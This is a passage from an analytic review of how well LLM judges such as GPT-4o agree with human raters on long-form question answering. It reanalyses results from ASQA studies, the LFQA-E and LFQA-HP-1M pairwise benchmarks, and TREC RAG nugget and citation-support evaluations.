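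With the fine-grained prompt, GPT-4o also tended to give higher scores to answers with rarer words, whereas people's scores on ANTIQUE and WikiEval showed no clear link to word rarity. This prompt gave the best agreement with people on ASQA, but it may have made the judge more responsive to rare words.

The evidence that GPT-4o prefers its own answers is weaker than the paper suggests. Xian and colleagues had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.0 judge one another's ASQA answers, and concluded that all three favoured themselves. Here are the win rates for the three pairings, as Xian and colleagues report them:

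| Pairing | GPT-4o as judge | Claude 3.5 as judge | Gemini 2.0 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's win rate against Claude 3.5 | 34% | 19% | 41% |
| GPT-4o's win rate against Gemini 2.0 | 74% | 74% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5's win rate against Gemini 2.0 | 84% | 94% | 61% |

Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.0 each gave their own answers a higher win rate than either of the other judges did, but GPT-4o did not. It preferred Claude's answers to its own in about two-thirds of comparisons, and Gemini gave GPT-4o a higher win rate against Claude than GPT-4o gave itself. Against Gemini's answers, GPT-4o gave itself a 74% win rate, the same as Claude gave it.

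The paper's case for self-preference in GPT-4o rests on comparisons with the seven weaker models. GPT-4o gave itself an average win rate of 92% against them, while Claude gave it 89% and Gemini gave it 79%. But Gemini also gave Claude a low win rate against the same models (83%), so it seems to have separated strong answers from weak ones less sharply in general. The remaining gap of about 3 points between GPT-4o and Claude as judges is weak evidence of favouritism.

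The study has no human ratings of the three large models' answers, so it can't show which judge was right. GPT-4o wrote none of the answers that people rated, so a preference for its own answers can't explain the correlations with human ratings.

### Reconciling the two ASQA results

Xian and colleagues attribute exact match's good performance on ASQA to the fact that it checks only for the short answers. That was equally true in 2024, when exact match lost badly, so it can't explain the difference between the studies.

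The published correlations aren't directly comparable, because the 2024 study used Pearson correlation with the average of three annotators and the 2025 study used rank correlations, apparently with one rater. Both differences can be roughly corrected. Against a single annotator, the 2024 figures fall to about 0.70 for GPT-4 and 0.44 for exact match. If the scores follow a bell curve, a Pearson correlation of $r$ corresponds to a Spearman correlation of

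$$\rho = \frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin\left(\frac{r}{2}\right)$$

which lowers the two figures slightly again.

| | 2024, as published | 2024, one rater and Spearman (estimate) | 2025, plain prompt | 2025, fine-grained prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 or GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Exact match | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.41 | – |

Exact match did almost equally well in both studies. It caught up with the LLM judge because the judge did much worse in 2025. The choice of statistic and the averaging of raters explain about 0.08 of GPT-4's fall from 0.76 to 0.42, but not the remaining 0.26.

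The difference between 0.68 with 75 answers and 0.42 with 343 is unlikely to be due to chance. A standard test gives a p-value of about 0.003. The 343 answers respond to only 50 questions, so they carry less information than 343 independent answers would. Counting them as only 50 answers, the most pessimistic assumption, raises the p-value to about 0.04.

GPT-3.5, Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B answered questions in both studies. If GPT-4 did well in 2024 because the answers were easier to judge, GPT-4o should have done well on these three models' answers in 2025. But its correlations with human ratings were only 0.33 for GPT-3.5, 0.29 for Llama-2-13B and 0.44 for Llama-3-8B, all far below the 0.68 estimated for 2024.

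Pooling answers from models of different quality may also have raised the 2024 figure, but probably not by much. If grades for one model's answers have a standard deviation of 25 points out of 100, removing the quality gaps between GPT-3.5, Vicuna and the two Llama-2 models would lower GPT-4's 0.76 to about 0.73.

Unreliable raters would lower both metrics' correlations by the same proportion, so noise alone can't explain why GPT-4's correlation was 1.6 times exact match's in 2024 but about equal to it in 2025. The rating criteria also changed, from one score for how accurately an answer resolved the question's ambiguity to separate scores for correctness and informativeness. If the new criteria had suited exact match better, its correlation should have risen, but it didn't.

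However, the two effects could have cancelled out for exact match. If the criteria suited exact match better but the raters were less reliable, its correlation could have stayed the same while GPT-4o's fell. A second rating of the same answers would test this.

**The judge's prompt** is the explanation with the most direct support, because the 2025 study varied the prompt while keeping the answers and human ratings the same. Switching from the plain prompt to the fine-grained one raised GPT-4o's correlation on ASQA from 0.42 to 0.55, which closes half of the remaining gap.

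The other half could come from the 2024 prompt, which also included graded examples, a rubric written specifically for ambiguous questions, and a reference answer. The criteria printed in the 2025 paper are general and don't mention ambiguity. The paper also doesn't say whether GPT-4o was given the reference. If it wasn't, it had to recall every name and date that an ASQA answer should contain, while exact match was computed from a list of them and the human raters had the reference on screen.

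*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025) found an effect of similar size in a controlled test on BIGGEN-Bench, which covers a broad set of tasks such as reasoning and tool use. GPT-4o's correlation with people was 0.67 when it had both written criteria and a reference, and 0.49 when it had neither. Averaging five GPT-4o scores added about 0.03 compared with taking a single, non-random score, so any averaging of GPT-4's repeated grades in 2024 would explain very little.

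GPT-4o's low ASQA scores in the 2025 study are some evidence that it had the reference. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that LLM judges without a reference score most answers near the top of the scale, because most answers look good in isolation. But GPT-4o's training may have covered enough of the facts for it to detect errors without a reference.

The 2024 study also used a different judge, an unspecified version of GPT-4, while the 2025 study used GPT-4o. In the one paper that tested both models under the same conditions, their scores on the expert pairs from ELI5 were only 2 points apart, so this change alone is unlikely to have caused a large drop.

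A weaker prompt is therefore the best explanation for GPT-4o's lower agreement with people, although the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure. Running the 2024 prompt on the 343 answers from 2025 would mostly show whether the prompt is the cause. For now, exact match is a reasonable alternative to an LLM judge with a plain prompt on questions like ASQA's, but GPT-4 in 2024 and GPT-4o in 2025 both agreed with people more than exact match did when their prompts spelled out the scoring criteria.

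## Choosing the better of two answers: LFQA-E and LFQA-HP-1M

The 2024 and 2025 studies had judges score one answer at a time. When GPT-4 and GPT-4o choose between two answers, their agreement with people varies much more. GPT-4 matched people on 85% of pairs in a 2023 test, while GPT-4o matched them on 62% and 69% in two larger 2026 tests.

### An early result of 85%

In *Benchmarking Foundation Models with Language-Model-as-an-Examiner*, Bai, Ying and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 both write the questions and judge the answers. GPT-4 had misjudged 18 of 100 answers in a trial on an existing dataset, and they attributed these errors to gaps in its knowledge. They reasoned that a model should be able to correctly answer questions it writes itself, and experts found no mistakes in GPT-4's answers to 100 of its own questions.

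The judging test used 100 of GPT-4's questions, with three models' answers to each picked at random. People scored the 300 answers from 1 to 5 and ranked the answers to each question, which gave 300 pairs. GPT-4 judged them without a reference.

| | Spearman | Kendall | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.197 | 0.147 | 47.3% |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.211 | 0.159 | 53.3% |
| ROUGE-L | 0.158 | 0.118 | 53.0% |
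| BLEU | 0.318 | 0.241 | 43.7% |
| BERTScore | 0.219 | 0.164 | 48.7% |
| GPT-4 | 0.633 | 0.554 | 85.3% |

With 300 pairs, the margin of error is about 4 points for GPT-4 and 6 for the others. GPT-4's lead is far larger than these margins. Neither BERTScore nor any version of ROUGE did measurably better than chance. BLEU has the highest correlation of the older metrics but the lowest pairwise accuracy. This can happen because the correlation pools answers to different questions, while each choice is between two answers to the same question. BLEU may have given higher scores on questions that drew better answers.

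Many of the pairs were probably easy to judge. Of the eight models in the study, only ChatGPT and Vicuna-13B were trained as chat assistants. GPT-4 gave full marks to at least 96% of their answers, but to no more than 63% of any other model's. If all eight models were sampled equally, 43% of the pairs set a chat assistant against one of the other six. A judge that got all of those right would need only 74% of the rest to reach 85% overall.

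The questions also suited GPT-4 as a judge, since it had generated them and could answer them. About a fifth were not long-form questions, because they needed only a single fact as an answer, such as which organisation publishes the World Economic Outlook.

### LFQA-E: close answers and a shared reference

Fan and colleagues published the final version of their benchmark, LFQA-E, at ICLR 2026. It has 1,618 questions and 7,323 pairs of answers. The English questions are recent posts from ELI5, and the Chinese ones come from practice papers for university entrance and from postgraduate entrance exams. Fan and colleagues deliberately made it hard to choose the better answer in each pair. The human answers in a pair had similar numbers of upvotes or similar exam marks, and the model answers came from Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, which ranked close together on a public leaderboard.

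Every question has an expert-checked reference answer. To label a pair, annotators listed the key points in the reference and looked for each one in both answers. They then chose the answer that covered the points better, or called a tie. This took about seven minutes per pair. Two people labelled each pair, and their agreement had a kappa of about 0.65. Three other annotators, all with doctorates, later did the same task to set a human baseline.

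The judges also saw the reference and could call a tie. This is how often each method gave the same verdict as the labels, in percent:

| | English | Chinese | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | 83.3 | 76.5 | 79.9 |
| GPT-5 | 64.8 | 60.1 | 62.5 |
| GPT-4o with G-Eval | 68.0 | 55.2 | 61.6 |
| o1-mini | 62.9 | 58.9 | 60.9 |
| GPT-4o with ChatEval | 70.7 | 49.9 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 63.5 | 56.7 | 60.1 |
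| GPT-4o | 61.7 | 53.2 | 57.5 |
| BERTScore | 54.1 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| ROUGE-1 | 55.5 | 49.7 | 52.6 |
| Length | 42.8 | 52.6 | 47.7 |

In English, GPT-4o was only 6 points ahead of ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, and 22 points behind people. The averages give both languages equal weight, although English has five times as many pairs. Weighting by the number of pairs raises GPT-4o's average to 60.3% and GPT-5's to 64.0%.

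The length rule, which presumably picks the longer answer, did worse than chance on the new English answers. It had matched experts on 68% of the 2023 pairs, which came from the same forum.

More elaborate procedures raised GPT-4o's English accuracy above the 61.7% it reached with the plain prompt, but even the best result was well below the human baseline. G-Eval, which gives the model written criteria and steps to follow, added 6 points in English and 2 in Chinese. ChatEval, which has several copies of the model discuss the answers before deciding, added 9 points in English but lowered Chinese accuracy by 3. The plain prompt already asked for a brief analysis before the verdict, and removing that request lowered English accuracy by only 0.3 points.

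### Ties

When the annotators called a tie, GPT-4o agreed 9.2% of the time in English and 14.6% in Chinese, the best results of the seven language models that Fan and colleagues compared on ties. Choosing at random among the three options (either answer or a tie) would have identified a third of the ties. DeepSeek-V3 identified 1.8% of the English ones.

These failures have a large effect on macro-F1, the benchmark's other measure. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for the three verdicts ("first", "second" and "tie"), so ties count as much as wins even though they are rarer. A judge that never calls a tie can't score above 67. In English, GPT-4o scored 46.4 and the human baseline scored 77.7.

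The effect on accuracy is smaller because ties are rare. The published scores make it possible to estimate how rare. ROUGE-1 almost never gives two long answers exactly the same score, so it gets nearly every tie wrong. Its English accuracy was 55.5% on all pairs and 57.5% with the ties removed. If $t$ is the share of ties, then

$$55.5 = 57.5 \times (1 - t)$$

and $t$ is about 3.5%. BERTScore's results give the same figure. In Chinese, the share is about 7.5%. Even a judge that recognised every tie would therefore gain only about 3 points over GPT-4o in English and 6 in Chinese.

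GPT-4o's accuracy rose by more than this when the researchers removed the ties and ran the judges again, to 66.3% in English and 61.4% in Chinese. The judges may have been unable to call a tie in the second run. If so, GPT-4o had earlier called some ties where people preferred one answer, and it often picked that answer once it had to choose.

The 3.5% share of ties is surprisingly low for answers that are supposed to be close. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare two chatbots' answers. Visitors called a tie in 11.4% of comparisons for the typical pair of models, and in 21.1% when the two models were closely matched. The LFQA-E annotators may have called fewer ties because they counted key points, and two long answers seldom cover a reference equally well.

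Some judges call ties too often. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), models compared passages from search results and called ties on 24% to 45% of pairs. This was their main failing, and they seldom preferred the worse passage. Avoiding ties can help when someone has to pick a winner. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports that a judge scoring answers one at a time gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. When the judge compared the answers directly, ties fell to 3.9%, and it chose the better answer in 78.5% of the pairs it had wrongly tied before.

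### How the judges go wrong

Fan and colleagues sorted the errors of two judges, DeepSeek-V3 and o1-mini, into four types. The most common were misidentifying the key points and failing to discount irrelevant or false material. The judges also contradicted themselves and sometimes gave no usable verdict.

GPT-4o made similar mistakes in the published examples. On a question about how police track down a fugitive, it marked down an answer for mentioning credit-card records, "which the standard answer specifically mentions as ineffective". There is nothing about credit cards in the reference answer.

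Another question was why swear words exist. According to the reference, English speakers came to see words of Germanic origin as crude because the lower classes used them. One answer made much the same point about class, using "pig" and "pork" as its example. GPT-4o chose the other answer, writing that the reference was not about class and that the "pig" and "pork" answer strayed from it.

In a third case, GPT-4o listed the strengths and weaknesses of two explanations of Benford's law, a pattern in the first digits of numbers, but didn't choose a winner, which the benchmark counts as an error. Such failures are easier to fix than bad judgement. For example, asking a small Qwen model to put its verdict between fixed tags raised its English accuracy from 49.6% to 59.7%.

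The judges also make some of the same mistakes. GPT-4o and o1-mini had a kappa of 0.425 with each other on the English pairs, or roughly 71% agreement, but each agreed with the human labels on only 62% to 63% of pairs. Both are OpenAI models, but GPT-4o agreed almost as well with DeepSeek-V3 (kappa 0.398). Agreement between two judges is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

### The rewritten human answers

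Fan and colleagues also used GPT-4o in building the benchmark. The exam answers were terse and the forum posts contained links and stray characters, so they had GPT-4o clean up both. In the prompt, they also requested "a more verbose version" that kept the original meaning. They checked 100 rewritten answers and found one with a new key point.

The paper's example suggests the check was lenient. A student gave "serious soil erosion" as one reason why the environment of Guizhou, a Chinese province, is fragile. GPT-4o's version adds that the erosion "has caused severe depletion of land resources", which the student never wrote.

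This matters most when a pair contains one human answer and one model answer, because GPT-4o could favour text it had partly written, although the 2025 study found only weak evidence that GPT-4o prefers its own answers. If both answers came from people, neither has that advantage, but the extra words could make the key points harder to find.

The rewriting probably isn't the main reason for the low scores. Pairs of model answers needed no rewriting, and on the Chinese questions every method did worse on those pairs. Qwen2.5-32B, which did none of the rewriting, was about as accurate as GPT-4o. It is also unclear how heavily GPT-4o edited the English answers, since one printed in the paper still begins "Ohhhhh so many ways."

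### LFQA-HP-1M: 1.3 million existing preferences

Jahan and colleagues built LFQA-HP-1M from existing preferences instead of hiring annotators. The dataset, which they presented at a language-resources conference in May 2026, has 1.3 million pairs of answers to about 300,000 questions. The pairs come from Chatbot Arena, the data that Xu and colleagues used in 2023, and SHP-2, a collection of Reddit and Stack Exchange posts. The team used Llama-4 to remove questions that did not meet their definition of long-form.

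Three language models chose the better answer in each of about 1,400 test pairs without seeing a reference answer. Each model judged every pair three times, and its majority verdict was used. GPT-4o was right on 69.4% of pairs, Llama-4-Scout on 68.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 68.3%. Giving GPT-4o definitions of nine qualities of a good answer raised its score only to 69.8%.

The team also trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on scores for the same nine qualities: specificity, grammar, fluency, completeness, coherence, relevance, conciseness, use of examples and factuality. If answers A and B have scores $a_k$ and $b_k$ for quality $k$, and $w_k$ is that quality's weight, a basic form of the model is

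$$P(\text{A is preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_k w_k (a_k - b_k)}}$$

Coherence had the largest weight (0.59), followed by completeness (0.41). If these weights apply directly to scores from 1 to 5, an answer that is one point more coherent and otherwise equal has a 64% chance of being preferred. Relevance had a negative weight. The researchers suggest that long-winded answers may score high on relevance without people liking them. The negative weight could also come from overlap between the qualities, since a complete and coherent answer is usually relevant too.

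The regression was right on 68.3% of pairs, about one percentage point below GPT-4o. The margin of error is about 2.4 points, so this difference doesn't show that either is better. When the researchers raised the language models' temperature and took one verdict instead of three, GPT-4o fell to 68.2% and Gemini rose to 69.3%.

Jahan and colleagues conclude that a simple, interpretable model can match the best judges. Their regression is simple, but it relies on language models to score coherence, completeness, relevance and fluency, and to help check factuality. It also learned its weights from about 3,500 pairs labelled in the same way as the test set, while GPT-4o had no training examples. The result shows that a weighted sum of separate scores can work as well as one overall verdict, but not that language models are unnecessary.

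### What forum votes do to the ceiling

The labels for most of these pairs come from SHP-2, where an answer counts as preferred if its score is higher than that of an answer posted earlier, so nobody directly compared the two answers. About 70% of the pairs sampled for training and testing are labeled this way, as are at least 95% of the pairs in the full dataset.

Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023) explain in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* why votes are a noisy guide to quality: people vote for many different reasons, an answer's position and presentation affect its votes, and answers that are already popular attract more. SHP-2's timing rule helps somewhat, because the winning answer had less time to collect votes, but it doesn't correct for jokes or for voters who can't tell whether an answer is true.

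Rosset and colleagues also trained a small model on Stack Exchange votes alone. It matched people's choices in the WebGPT comparisons 51.1% of the time, about the same as guessing. A larger model might have learned more from the same votes.

The experts in the 2023 study chose the more upvoted of two human answers 62% of the time on average. An expert who matched the forum labels at that rate and the other labels 80% of the time would score about 67% on LFQA-HP-1M, slightly below GPT-4o. This estimate is rough because the 62% comes from 65 pairs that the researchers selected differently, but 69% could be close to the best possible score.

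Suppose that a share $q$ of the labels name the better answer and that the judge picks the better answer with probability $a$. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the mistakes in the labels, it will match this share of them:

$$aq + (1-a)(1-q)$$

The judge gets credit when both are right and also when both are wrong. For GPT-4o's 69.4%, this gives:

| Labels that name the better answer | How often GPT-4o would really be right |
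|---|---|
| 100% | 69% |
| 90% | 74% |
| 80% | 82% |
| 75% | 89% |
| 70% | 99% |

A mediocre judge scored against perfect labels could have the same published accuracy as a nearly perfect judge scored against poor labels. If GPT-4o and the voters are swayed by the same things, such as a confident tone, GPT-4o's true accuracy would be lower than the table shows. Only expert labels for some of the same pairs could show how accurate it is.

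### Order, length, cycles and typos

Jahan and colleagues also tested for several known weaknesses of LLM judges. Some of these tests compare a judge's verdicts with one another, so noisy labels affect them less.

| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama-4-Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy after swapping the answers, in points | +0.5 | −2.0 | −1.7 |
| Errors that chose the longer answer | 248 | 248 | 232 |
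| Errors that chose the shorter answer | 171 | 184 | 199 |
| Preference cycles | 4.7% | 15.3% | 12.2% |

A judge has position bias if its verdict depends on which answer comes first. Swapping the answers barely changed GPT-4o's accuracy, but accuracy is a poor test of this bias. A judge that always picked the first answer would be right about half the time in either order, even though swapping the answers would flip every verdict. The share of pairs on which the judge picks the same answer in both orders would measure the bias directly.

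**Length.** GPT-4o chose the longer answer in 248 of its 419 errors (59%) and the shorter one in the other 171. If people preferred the longer answer about half the time, this imbalance is too large to be chance, while Llama-4-Scout's could be. If the 77 additional errors in favor of longer answers all came from a preference for length, removing that preference would raise GPT-4o's accuracy by about 5 points. Some of the imbalance may instead come from the forum readers who voted. They may skip a better answer because it is long, and GPT-4o's choice of that answer would then count as an error.

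A judge's verdicts form a cycle if it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, because no ranking of the three answers fits them. Three choices can come out in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so guessing would produce cycles 25% of the time. The guessing rate is probably higher in this study, because the researchers seem to leave out sets in which the first two choices already rule out a cycle. GPT-4o's rate was 4.7%, well below even 25%. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) says other research has found that cycles are common and that weaker judges produce more of them.

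Cycles are a problem when a developer uses pairwise choices to rank many systems. Bai and colleagues ranked answers with merge sort, which saves comparisons by assuming that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. When a judge breaks this rule, the ranking can depend on which pairs were compared. But a judge with few cycles isn't necessarily accurate, since one that always picked the longer answer would produce none, apart from ties.

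The researchers used two programs to alter the answers. Replacing words with synonyms lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 2.6% relative to the original, and small spelling changes lowered it by 10.7%, which would take it from about 69% to 62%. The programs chose changes that would fool a different, smaller model, so ordinary typos might do less harm. The test also assumes that people would still prefer the same answer after the changes. That is reasonable for synonyms, but many readers would mark down an answer full of misspellings, so part of the drop may not be a fault in GPT-4o.

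### Why accuracy fell from 85% to the 60s

The quality gap between the answers probably explains much of the fall on LFQA-E. Suppose that a judge perceives the true gap $d$ between two answers plus a random error that follows a bell curve with standard deviation $s$. It will pick the better answer with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{d}{s}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. A judge that is right 85% of the time would be right about 70% of the time if the gap were half as large, and 64% if it were a third as large. The judge's skill would be the same in all three cases. Bai and colleagues compared models of very different strength, while Fan and colleagues looked for answers of similar quality.

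People still matched 83% of the English labels, so how close the answers are can't fully explain GPT-4o's lower agreement. However, the people followed a careful procedure, and GPT-4o gained up to 9 points when it had one too. The tie option accounts for roughly 5 of the 24 points between GPT-4's 85.3% and GPT-4o's 61.7% in English, judging by how much GPT-4o improved without ties. Noise in the labels also lowers agreement, but it can't explain the gap between GPT-4o and people, because both were compared with the same labels.

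For LFQA-HP-1M, noisy labels are the more likely cause. The judges had to choose a winner, so a reluctance to call ties could not lower their scores, and LFQA-HP-1M did not select for close pairs, whereas LFQA-E did. GPT-4o, two other language models and a regression trained on the labels all scored between 68% and 70%, as expected if label noise limited the scores. The similar scores could also mean that all four have the same weaknesses, particularly since the regression used scores from language models.

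### Newer judges

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which averaged 62.5% and 60.6% on LFQA-E, both date from 2025. Stronger models now exist, so these scores don't show how well a current judge would do. The most similar tests of newer judges use much longer texts.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested several models as judges on documents averaging about 9,250 tokens (word pieces). Two of their six datasets require a choice between two texts. With a plain prompt, GPT-5.2 agreed with expert preferences on 52.7% of creative-writing pairs, and GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, on 59.1%. In choosing which of two medical reviews had more insight, they scored 41.1% and 50.6%, while the older and smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 56.1%. That dataset has only 180 comparisons, and both tasks depend heavily on taste or specialist knowledge. The results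 are weak evidence of how well these models judge answers to explanatory questions, such as how a jellyfish works, but they show that a newer model isn't automatically a better judge.

People may agree less about such texts too. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, had experts rank long reports on computer-science questions, with ties allowed. The experts agreed with one another on 55.0% of preferences, which left little room for an automatic score to do better. A score based on Gemini 2.5 Flash's judgments agreed with them on 51.6%. On ResearchQA, another set of research questions, the experts agreed 84% of the time and the judge matched them 75% of the time. But the judge doesn't always agree more with experts when they agree more with one another. On OpenScholar, experts agreed on 68% and the judge matched them on only 50%.

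## Claim recall with a language model as checker: the TREC nugget evaluations

In the 2024 study, claim recall correlated at only 0.43 with human scores for ELI5 answers. Counting claims may be a poor way to grade long answers, or this version may just have been crude. It used three claims from one Reddit post and an entailment model that may have done no better than always answering "no". In 2024, the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly evaluation run by the US standards agency NIST, tested a more careful version. This one drew its facts from many documents and used GPT-4o as the checker.

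The test was part of a track on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a collection of documents and writes an answer from what it finds. Teams answered 301 queries from Bing's search logs in up to 400 words each. One query was "why was dame van winkle portrayed so negatively".

### From documents to a score

TREC assessors first graded answers by nuggets in 2003. A nugget is one short fact that a good answer should contain. Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues (2024), in *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, describe AutoNuggetizer, which automates the work in four steps:

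1. NIST assessors, or a language model in their place, decide which passages relate to the query.
2. GPT-4o reads those passages in batches of ten and keeps updating a list of up to 30 nuggets, each at most 12 words long.
3. GPT-4o labels a nugget "vital" if a good answer must contain it and "okay" if it is worthwhile but not essential. The program keeps the 20 most important.
4. GPT-4o reads an answer and decides whether it fully supports, partially supports or does not support each nugget.

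The main score counts only vital nuggets with full support:

$$V_{\text{strict}} = \frac{\text{vital nuggets that the answer fully supports}}{\text{all vital nuggets}}$$

A more lenient version gives half credit for partial support, and a weighted version also counts each okay nugget as half a vital one. A system's overall score is its average over all queries.

One query asked how African rulers contributed to the triangle trade. GPT-4o labelled one system's answer like this:

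| | Full support | Partial support | No support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 vital nuggets | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 okay nuggets | 2 | 4 | 0 |

The strict vital score is 4/9, or 0.44. Half credit for partial support raises it to 5.5/9, or 0.61. The weighted score is (5.5 + 0.5 × 4)/(9 + 0.5 × 6), or 0.63.

A NIST assessor graded the same answer against an edited list with six vital nuggets and found only one, for a score of 0.17. Part of the gap comes from the lists, as the assessor's vital nuggets included one about rulers encouraging European traders to come to their ports, which the answer never mentions. The rest comes from differences in judgement. Both lists had a vital nugget about rulers taking captives to coastal slave forts. The answer says that captives went to the coast but doesn't mention forts, and GPT-4o marked the nugget as fully supported while the assessor marked it as unsupported.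 The assessor also found no support for the nugget that rulers' cooperation enabled a large-scale slave trade, although the answer calls their involvement "essential for the success of the transatlantic slave trade".

### Ranking systems and ranking answers

*The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports the full comparison. Assessors graded the answers of 45 systems to 56 queries. For 36 queries, they edited a list of nuggets drafted by GPT-4o, which took about an hour per query. For the other 20, they wrote the list themselves, which took about two and a half hours per query. The assessor who prepared each list then matched its nuggets to the answers without seeing GPT-4o's labels.

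On the 36 queries with edited lists, the fully automatic scores ranked the 45 systems in nearly the same order as the assessors' scores, with a Kendall correlation ($\tau$) of 0.887. If there were no ties, the two rankings put about 94% of pairs of systems in the same order (a share of $(1+\tau)/2$).

Agreement was much lower on single queries. When the researchers ranked the 45 answers to one query at a time, the correlation averaged 0.490, which means agreement on roughly 75% of answer pairs. They conclude that the method is not good enough to diagnose individual answers.

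Both figures can be true because averaging over 36 queries reduces random errors to about a sixth. The earlier report, which used 21 queries, found a correlation of 0.783 between the two rankings of systems.

When the researchers replaced the automatic list with the human-edited one and left only the matching to GPT-4o, the single-query correlation rose from 0.490 to 0.662, which means about 83% of pairs were ordered the same way. Much of the disagreement about single answers therefore came from which facts were on the list rather than from whether an answer contained them. The effect was larger when the researchers pooled all answers to all queries, with the correlation rising from 0.328 to 0.599. A query can look easy with one list and hard with another, which affects comparisons between queries more than comparisons within one.

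The 0.887 correlation may overstate agreement, because GPT-4o had drafted the lists that the assessors edited. On the 20 queries where assessors wrote their own lists, the correlation between system rankings was 0.727. Some of that drop comes from using fewer queries, since a subset of 20 queries with edited lists gave 0.826. The remaining difference of 0.10 could be due to chance, or it could arise because assessors who start from GPT-4o's draft end up with a list more like GPT-4o's own.

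### How well GPT-4o matched nuggets to answers

GPT-4o and the assessors labelled the same answers against the same edited nuggets, so their labels are directly comparable:

| | Full support | Partial support | No support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors | 35.6% | 6.6% | 57.9% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 18.7% | 54.1% |

GPT-4o and the human raters both chose full support in 23.8% of cases. On the strict score, which ignores partial support, they agreed on about 85% of nuggets, with a kappa of about 0.65. That is clearly better than a program that never gave credit, which would have agreed with the raters on 64%. The published test of TRUE, the older checker, could not show that TRUE does better than such a program, though nobody has run the two checkers on the same nuggets.

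When GPT-4o marked a nugget as fully supported, the assessor agreed 88% of the time. But GPT-4o marked only two-thirds of the nuggets that the assessor judged fully supported, so its strict scores were too low. The results were nearly the same for nuggets that people wrote from scratch.

Only one assessor labelled each answer. A kappa of 0.65 might be as high as a second assessor would reach, or well below it.

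### The 2025 rounds

The next year's queries were longer, at two or three sentences each. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 22 of them. Four language models now proposed the nuggets, and GPT-4.1 merged their lists and matched nuggets to answers. Agreement with the assessors on individual answers was again highest when only the matching was automatic.

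The track published average scores for 20 systems that assessors had graded entirely by hand. In these averages, the Kendall correlation between automatic and manual scores is about 0.84 when only the matching is automatic and 0.82 when every step is. Twenty systems are too few to tell those two figures apart. Including some very weak systems also raises both correlations, since the assessors' scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.39. Among the ten systems the assessors scored highest, the fully automatic correlation falls to about 0.66.

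The bias also changed direction between years. In 2024, GPT-4o gave full support less often than the assessors did. In 2025, GPT-4.1 used the same nuggets as the assessors but scored all 20 systems higher, averaging 0.34 against their 0.25. The cause is unclear because the model, the queries and the style of question had all changed. A correction based on the 2024 scores would have moved the 2025 scores further from the assessors' scores.

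Another 2025 track asked systems for 250-word reports to help readers judge whether a news article is trustworthy. For *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (Zhang, Smucker and Clarke, 2026), assessors researched 30 articles on the web and wrote the lists themselves, with a total of 551 short answers. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b then checked the reports against those lists. Its ranking of 26 systems had a Kendall correlation of 0.872 with the assessors' ranking, so agreement can be good even when a language model didn't draft the lists.

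The model gave the same label as the assessor for 86.7% of the listed answers, but a program that always chose "absent" would have matched about as often, because the assessors marked 86.4% of the answers as absent from the report. The kappa of 0.50 shows that the model did better than chance, but it was still unreliable for judging whether one report contained one fact. Its ranking of systems was more reliable because each system's score combined 551 such labels.

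### Do the cited passages support the answer?

Nugget scores show whether an answer contains the right facts, but not whether its other statements have any basis. TREC tested this separately. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, compared GPT-4o with NIST assessors on whether the first passage cited for a sentence fully, partially or not at all supported it. Assessors labelled the sentences for 22 queries from scratch. For 14 other queries, they saw GPT-4o's label and could change it. (The kappas below are calculated from the published counts.)

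| | From scratch | Editing GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences labelled | 6,742 | 4,165 |
| Same label | 56% | 72% |
| Kappa | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| "No support", assessors | 35% | 31% |
| "No support", GPT-4o | 18% | 19% |

The rise from 56% to 72% doesn't show that GPT-4o was right more often than the first figure suggests, because people who see a label may keep it when the case is unclear, and the two groups of queries were different. The most serious disagreements, in which GPT-4o's label was full support and the assessor's was no support, were about as common in both conditions (5.9% and 6.3%), so the rise came from fewer mild disagreements.

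Another person relabelled 537 of the disagreements between GPT-4o and the assessors. For the queries labelled from scratch, this person sided with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the assessor 31% of the time. If they had also accepted every label on which the two agreed, their labels would have matched GPT-4o's on about 78% of sentences and the assessor's on about 70%. This is one person's view, but it suggests that much of the 44% disagreement was noise in the human labels. Assessors sometimes missed a supporting statement in the middle or at the end of a passage, while GPT-4o sometimes chose "partial support" for a passage that was only on a similar theme.

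GPT-4o overused the "partial support" label in both of TREC's comparisons. This made it look harsh on the strict nugget score, which gives no credit for partial support. It looked lenient on the citation score, which gives half credit, because many of its partial labels went to sentences that the assessors had marked as unsupported. For citations, as for nuggets, the ranking of systems was more reliable than the individual labels, with Kendall correlations above 0.79.

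### Physicians and HealthBench

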